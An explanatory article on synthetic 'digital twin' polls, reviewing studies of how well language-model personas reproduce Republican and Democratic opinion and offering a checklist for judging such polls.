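A model that exaggerates a party's views may be repeating what the other side believes about that party. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking what partisans believe about each other. On these questions, a model that answers like a Republican should differ from one that answers the way Democrats imagine a Republican would.

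The researchers had base models invent life stories by answering ten open-ended interview questions. A second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones or drifted into irrelevant text. The stories averaged about 2,100 words. The researchers generated about 40,000 of them, asked each fictional narrator for demographic details and party, and matched the narrators to real survey respondents.

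In one test, partisans rated both parties on traits such as morality and intelligence. The *hostility gap* is the difference between the ratings a party gets from its own members and from its opponents. The table compares two kinds of persona in Mistral-Small with a more elaborate method in GPT-4o that first analyses the life story from several expert viewpoints. The last column shows the typical spread of ratings within a group, calculated by dividing the gap by Cohen's d.

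| | Hostility gap: Democrats / Republicans | Typical spread: Democrats / Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 / 1.61 | 0.74 / 0.71 |
| Mistral-Small, short description ("You are ...") | 0.44 / 0.39 | 1.01 / 0.87 |
| Mistral-Small, interview | 1.02 / 1.07 | 1.02 / 0.85 |
| GPT-4o, expert analysis | 1.26 / 1.49 | 0.35 / 0.40 |

With a short description, Mistral-Small understated the gap, with ratios of about 0.27 and 0.24, so a model playing a partisan does not always exaggerate. The interviews raised the ratios to 0.62 and 0.67. GPT-4o came closest to the human gap, but its answers varied only about half as much as people's. The GPT-4o test used a different method as well as a different model, so it is unclear from this comparison which of the two reduced the variation.

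Another test measured how partisans think the other side rates them and its own members. Real partisans overestimate how extreme those ratings are. With short descriptions, Llama-3.1-70B underestimated it. With interviews, the model overestimated it, as people do, and its gap for Republicans was 1.01, close to the human gap of 1.18. For Democrats, the effect was still far too small, with a Cohen's d of 0.14 compared with 0.76 in people.

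The longer stories did not help every model equally. With them, Qwen2-72B's gap for Republicans on this test was 2.72, more than twice the human figure, while shorter life stories from an earlier method gave a closer result (2.13). Internal consistency seems to matter as well as length. Kang and colleagues found that using the second model to reject inconsistent answers reduced the distance between Mistral-Small's answer distribution and the human one by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

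These tests measure what partisans think of each other, so success on them does not show that a life story would correct the 85% and 20% figures on the minimum wage. Long stories can also leak answers if they mention political opinions.

### Predicting from a person's other answers

A respondent's real answers provide information that a party label or an invented story cannot. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. It gave three open-weight models each respondent's background and answers to 28 questions, and asked the models to predict that person's answers to 14 others. About 600 respondents had enough data for each prediction.

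| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 46.6% |
| Statistical model, five background characteristics | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest, background and 28 answers | 58.3% |

A *random forest* is a standard statistical method, trained here on the answers of about 960 other respondents. The language models had no such examples. Ku and colleagues emphasise that the best one, Qwen3.5, reached roughly 90% of the random forest's accuracy. But always choosing the most common answer would have been right 46.6% of the time, and the prompt included the overall distribution of answers. Qwen3.5 improved on that baseline by 5.5 percentage points, a little under half of the random forest's 11.7.

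Predictions based on background characteristics, including party, were barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The 28 other answers were much more informative, partly because some concerned closely related subjects. For example, a model predicting how much a person cared about the presidential election was given whether that person voted and how closely they followed the campaign.

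Accuracy also depended heavily on the question. The language models averaged 67% accuracy on the question of which party would do most to improve welfare. On an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China, the central division in Taiwanese politics, they averaged 23%, compared with 56% for the random forest.

On average, the predictions from every method varied less than the real answers. Their standard deviation was 67% to 85% of the real figure for the language models and 72% for the random forest. Some of the lost variation therefore comes from predicting individuals with limited information, whatever the method, much as predicting "support" for every Democrat makes the party look unanimous.

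The survey did not include American parties, so the accuracy figures may not apply to Republicans and Democrats. The method also reduces only the number of questions a pollster has to ask, not the number of respondents. To predict a Republican's view of the minimum wage this way, a pollster needs that person's answers to 28 other questions.

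## Judging what a synthetic poll says about Republicans and Democrats

Companies have begun to sell generated survey answers as polls, with percentages for the whole public and for each party. If such a *synthetic poll* reports that 61% of Republicans support a policy, readers also need to know how the company determined which simulated respondents were Republicans.

### How companies make and sell synthetic polls

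Surveys of people are slow and getting harder to run. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) estimate in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* that only 0.5% to 2% of Americans will answer a pollster's calls and texts and complete an interview. Simulated respondents, often called *digital twins* in the industry, are always available. In its *Digital Twins Validation Benchmark Study 2*, StatSocial advertises "Probability-panel accuracy" in under two hours, a probability panel being a group of people recruited at random. By the company's own figures, the twins fall just short of that standard, with a typical error of 3.3 percentage points compared with 1 to 3 for probability panels, but they beat online panels that people sign up for themselves, which have an error of 5 to 6 points.

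*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, describes two other sellers, Aaru and Electric Twin, presenting their methods at an Oxford conference on polling in the 2024 election. Gallup, an established pollster, announced in 2026 that it was researching the technology.

To make a synthetic poll, a company typically writes a description of each simulated respondent, has a language model answer the questions as that person, and weights the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. The description includes the respondent's party. If it is based on a real survey respondent, the company can copy the party that person gave. If it is based on Census data, which don't include party, the company has to predict the party, which statisticians call *imputation*.

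A prompt's wording can cause problems even when the party it states is real. An example persona in *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025) includes the line "you identify more as a moderate and vote more with the Independent party", but independents have no such party to vote with. For partisans, the same template gives away the answer to the survey's question about which party should control Congress.

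### Accurate on Trump, inaccurate on zoning

Morris's test was the first in a series by Verasight, a company that sells surveys of people and therefore benefits if synthetic polls look bad. But Verasight has published its prompts, and some of its results support the method.

Morris described 1,500 real respondents to several OpenAI models and asked for the answer each person would most likely give. The average error ranged from 4 points for the best model, GPT-4o-mini, to 23 for the worst. Morris could identify the best model only by comparing them all with a real survey, and a buyer trying to avoid paying for a survey won't have one.

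GPT-4o-mini put Trump's job approval at 39%, compared with 42% among the real respondents. It did much worse on a proposal to limit local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes. Among real respondents, 28% favoured the proposal, 43% opposed it and 29% didn't know. The model's figures were 59%, 41% and 0%. Even with the "don't know" answers left out, only 39% of the real respondents favoured the proposal, compared with the model's 59%.

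Adding more information about each person does not reliably make a synthetic poll accurate. *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2025) tested descriptions that added whether the person had voted in a 2024 primary and in that year's general election, and what they thought of Trump's tariffs. It also switched to GPT-5 and told the model to reason step by step. The resulting estimate of the 2026 congressional vote was within one point of the survey. But of the four setups tested, this one gave the worst estimate of Trump's approval, and it was off by 11.3 points on a question about deporting undocumented immigrants or giving them legal status.

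The best setup was different for each of the three questions. With so few questions, some of that may be chance, but a buyer still has no rule for choosing a setup in advance. The added attitudes did improve the match with individual respondents. Morris and colleagues suggest that the totals got worse because the model assigned undecided people to the wrong side.

### A stronger attempt, and the errors by party

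For their June 2026 test, Morris and colleagues tried to build the best synthetic poll they could, THESEUS. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from Census data, then used about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, 2024 vote, personal finances and news sources. They gave each full profile to GPT-5.4, which assigned a probability to every possible answer to 16 questions. One profile describes a Black man in South Carolina, aged 45 to 64, an independent who calls himself very liberal and did not vote in 2024.

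THESEUS was off by 1.8 points on the congressional vote and 2.1 on Trump's approval, about as close as a second real poll of 1,000 people would come. Party, ideology and past vote together account for over 95% of the variation in answers to those two questions, so a profile that includes them nearly contains the answer. Errors were larger on other questions, at 8.8 points on statehood for Washington, DC, 9.2 on deportation, and 12.8 on how much people had heard about the January 2026 US strike in Venezuela, which happened after the model was trained.

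Over all 16 questions, the average error was 6.6 points for the public as a whole, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. Some of the parties' errors cancelled out in the total. In a real poll with 300 Democrats, sampling error would average a little over 2 points for a figure near 50%, so 13.8 is a very large error. Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 barely reduced the overall error, from 6.8 points to 6.7, and the error by party stayed near 11.

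Step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall error most, from about 8.0 points to 6.7. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference. Adding current news to the prompts made the results worse on most questions, because the model based each person's answer on the national picture in the news.

THESEUS also depended heavily on people. The researchers estimated that the 15,000 interviews would cost about $65,000 to $70,000 on Verasight's panel. The prompt specified how often the model should answer "don't know", ranging from 2–5% of the time on presidential approval to 18–35% on obscure policies.

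### Fourteen Senate races

A model can do well on an old poll because its training data included the results. Testing it on an election that hasn't happened yet rules this out. Five weeks before the November 2026 midterms, Verasight had GPT-6-sol predict the votes of 1,000 simulated people in each of 14 states with competitive Senate races. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares the predictions with preliminary results and with polling averages from the same day.

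| | Synthetic | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight. Its square equals the squared lean plus the variance around that lean, so each method's error can be recalculated without its overall lean. This gives about 6.0 points for the synthetic forecasts and 5.1 for the polls. Much of the difference between the two methods therefore comes from the synthetic forecasts being too Republican overall, and less from errors in individual states.

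Fourteen races are too few to establish how large the polls' advantage usually is. Verasight had also matched the simulated voters' profiles to the 2024 election results and to Pew Research Center's figures on party identification, so the simulated results didn't come from the model alone. A useful baseline without a language model would be each state's 2024 result, shifted by the change in the national polls.

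Differences between groups of simulated voters were usually in the right direction (a correlation of 0.79 with the CNN Voter Poll) but too small. The largest errors were for young voters, independents and people who hadn't voted in 2024. Verasight has also generated answers to several questions from the 2026 Cooperative Election Study, whose real results were still unpublished. Comparing the two will test the method on more than vote choice.

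### Exaggerated groups and blurred parties

Pew Research Center, which itself polls people, tested digital twins from different AI models against high-quality polls in September 2026, including on topical questions. Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* that the twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. In another part of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some opinions look nearly universal.

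In THESEUS, by contrast, simulated Democrats weren't left-leaning enough and simulated Republicans weren't right-leaning enough, so both groups were too close to an even split. This conflicts with Pew's result less than it seems to, because Pew found exaggeration in demographic groups, and a large error for Republicans could go in either direction.

Verasight's own tests also changed direction between 2025 and 2026. In 2025, Morris concluded that the models exaggerated polarisation, especially among Black respondents. GPT-4o-mini put Black respondents' disapproval of Trump at 85%, when the real figure was 70%. The methods differed between the two years in several ways that could explain the reversal.

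| | August 2025 | June 2026 (THESEUS) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5.4 |
| Source of party and ideology | The respondent's own answers | Predictions from demographics and location |
| What the model returned | The single most likely answer | A probability for every answer |
| "Don't know" | Almost never chosen | Prompt suggested how often |
| Main error between groups | Too polarised | Parties too close to 50/50 |

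Asking a model for each person's most likely answer exaggerates agreement, because everyone who fits a description gets the majority's opinion. Asking for probabilities avoids this, but a model that spreads them too evenly across the answers for every person will understate the differences between groups. The suggested "don't know" rates also lower the majority's share in each party.

How THESEUS assigned party may matter even more. Morris and colleagues used separate statistical models for party, ideology and past vote, each based on demographics and location. None of these models used the others' predictions, so they could easily make the same simulated person both a Democrat and a Trump voter.

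In a hypothetical population, half the people live in places where 70% are Democrats and 70% voted for Harris, and the other half live in places where both figures are 30%. If a program assigns party and vote independently within each place, only 58% of the simulated Democrats will be Harris voters. Pew's figure for real Democrats in 2024 was 95%. A language model given these profiles would describe Democrats as closely divided, even if it judged every profile perfectly. The error would barely show in the national total, and weighting each trait to its correct overall share wouldn't correct how the traits are combined.

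This would also explain a result that Morris and colleagues call paradoxical. THESEUS did not understate how uniform opinion is among Black voters, young people or college graduates, who also lean heavily Democratic. Race, age and education came from the Census data and were used in every prediction, so the predictions preserved their links with party and vote.

The explanation is still unproven. The researchers checked the predicted traits one at a time and found them off by about 3.6 points nationally, but that check can't detect wrong combinations of traits. They subtracted the 3.6 from the overall error of 6.6 points and attributed the remaining 3.0 to the language model, which isn't sound because the two figures measure errors on different questions. Predicting traits separately also wouldn't explain the Senate test, where differences between demographic groups were also too small.

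A direct test would give GPT-5.4 the real party, ideology and vote of survey respondents and again ask for probabilities. If the parties moved apart to their true positions, the predicted traits caused the original error. Most of the academic comparisons that found exaggeration ratios well above 1 gave their models real party labels. No standard correction exists, because moving every party figure towards the middle would improve some synthetic polls and make others worse.

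### What synthetic polls are good for

Morris, though a critic of synthetic polls, suggests using generated answers to find bugs in survey software, or as a rough expectation that helps researchers notice a surprising result in a real survey. A pollster could also use them to try out a questionnaire. If the model gives the same answer for almost every simulated person, the question may be too one-sided, but the model may equally be failing to vary its answers on that question.

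Harvard's Ash Center compares synthetic polling to the way campaigns have long searched social media for reactions to political news. Unlike those searches, a model can answer questions nobody has posted about, generate more data on groups too small to poll reliably, and respond to follow-up questions. Bang and colleagues' test gives some support for using models to study small groups. The best model's estimate of a party's opinion was as accurate as a sample of 35 party members. Such an estimate would add little to a national poll that interviews hundreds of Republicans, but it might help a poll with ten Republicans from one county. The smaller the group, though, the less real data there is for checking the model.

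Political campaigns are interested in simulated focus groups, in which a model plays voters discussing a message. Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, who studies when parties can reasonably use them. These simulations seem least risky for producing ideas. If a simulated Republican objects to a slogan, the campaign can put that objection to real Republicans, and a bad suggestion wastes only a little time. Using the simulation to choose the final slogan is riskier, since the model may be repeating a stereotype. Greenwood (2026), in the trade magazine article *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters*, similarly tells campaign professionals that synthetic respondents may offer some useful predictions but differ fundamentally from people.

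Using a synthetic poll to explore which way opinion leans is harder to defend in general. THESEUS's estimates were broadly higher where real support was higher, and the differences between groups of simulated Senate voters were mostly in the right direction. But the model put the majority on the wrong side of the zoning question, which was exactly the kind of new question for which someone would want an inexpensive first look.

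Forecasting elections is a more natural use of synthetic polls, because the forecasts can eventually be checked against the result. Verasight's error of 8.3 points was larger than that of the polls, but close enough that a better method might match them. *Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) also applied silicon samples to the 2026 midterms.

### Measurement or forecast

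Morris and colleagues call synthetic samples "predictions" and "not measurements of public opinion", a distinction that affects what conclusions a synthetic poll can support. A survey is a measurement because its result depends on what people think when they answer. If many Republicans change their minds about tariffs this week, next week's survey will show the change, apart from sampling error. A language model's answer will stay the same unless its training or prompt includes news of the change.

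Surveys also depend on models, as defenders of synthetic polls can point out, but those models start from current answers to the question itself. Pollsters weight their samples, and many estimate opinion in small areas with *multilevel regression and poststratification*, which predicts the answers of people nobody interviewed. A synthetic poll on a new question has no current answers, so it relies on answers to older questions and on what people have written.

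A good forecast can still be more accurate than a measurement such as a survey of 20 Republicans. The distinction matters because readers need different evidence to trust each one. They can trust a survey to some extent, even on a new question, because they know how random sampling works. They can trust a forecast only if the same method has done well on similar questions when checked against votes or surveys of people.

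There is also a political objection to synthetic polls, which is that even a correct prediction of what Republicans would say doesn't give any actual Republicans the chance to say it. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods and innovation, sees polls as a way for the public to have a voice. When asked whether Pew uses AI in place of respondents, Kennedy said no and cited ethical as well as scientific concerns.

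### A checklist for readers

- **Did anyone ask people this question, and when?** If so, their answers deserve more weight than the model's.
- **How did each simulated Republican become one?** If the seller predicted party, ask what share of its simulated Democrats voted for Harris in 2024. A figure far below 95% means the party results are unreliable.
- **Does the description contain the answer?** Someone who "votes with the Republican party" tells the model nothing new by choosing a Republican for Congress.
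- **How large was the error for each party?** A small error for the whole public can hide errors of more than 10 points in both parties.
- **Did the test use similar questions?** Accuracy on Trump's approval is weak evidence of accuracy on zoning.
- **Could the model have seen the results in training?** The best tests use polls or elections from afterwards.
- **Did the seller choose the model and prompt before seeing the real answers?** Picking the best of several setups afterwards makes the method look better than it is.
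- **Did it beat a simple guess?** For a party, the minimum is the public's overall answer. The party's answer in the last survey is a tougher comparison.
- **How many simulated people said "don't know"?** A share near zero on an obscure policy is a warning sign, and so is a share that the prompt dictated.
- **What does the margin of error cover?** If the seller calculated it from the number of simulated people, it leaves out the model's own errors, which are usually much larger.
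- **Which model version did the seller use, and on what date?** Bisbee and colleagues got different ratings from the same prompt three months apart.

### Three claims, rewritten

These claims are invented, but the first two use the errors from THESEUS.

A report on a synthetic poll might say that a poll of 5,000 voters found that 78% of Republicans want to deport all undocumented immigrants, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. A more accurate version would say that a language model predicts the 78% figure and that nobody interviewed any Republicans on this question. It would also replace the margin of error with the method's error in a test on 16 questions, where it missed Republicans' answers by 11.7 points on average.

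The 1.4-point margin of error would be correct for 5,000 randomly chosen people. Even in a real survey, the margin for Republicans alone would be wider, because they are only part of the sample.

> **Claim:** Our digital twins match real polls to within about two points.
>
> **Rewritten:** On Trump's approval and the congressional vote, our estimates for all adults came within about two points of a survey. Across all 16 questions we tested, the average error was 6.6 points for all adults, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats.

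In the next example, the seller ran the same questions in April and September but changed to a newer model in July.

> **Claim:** Republicans have cooled on tariffs since the spring, an AI poll shows.
>
> **Rewritten:** Our estimate of Republican support for tariffs was 6 points lower in September than in April. We changed models in between and have not asked the new model the April questions, so we cannot tell whether Republicans' opinions changed.
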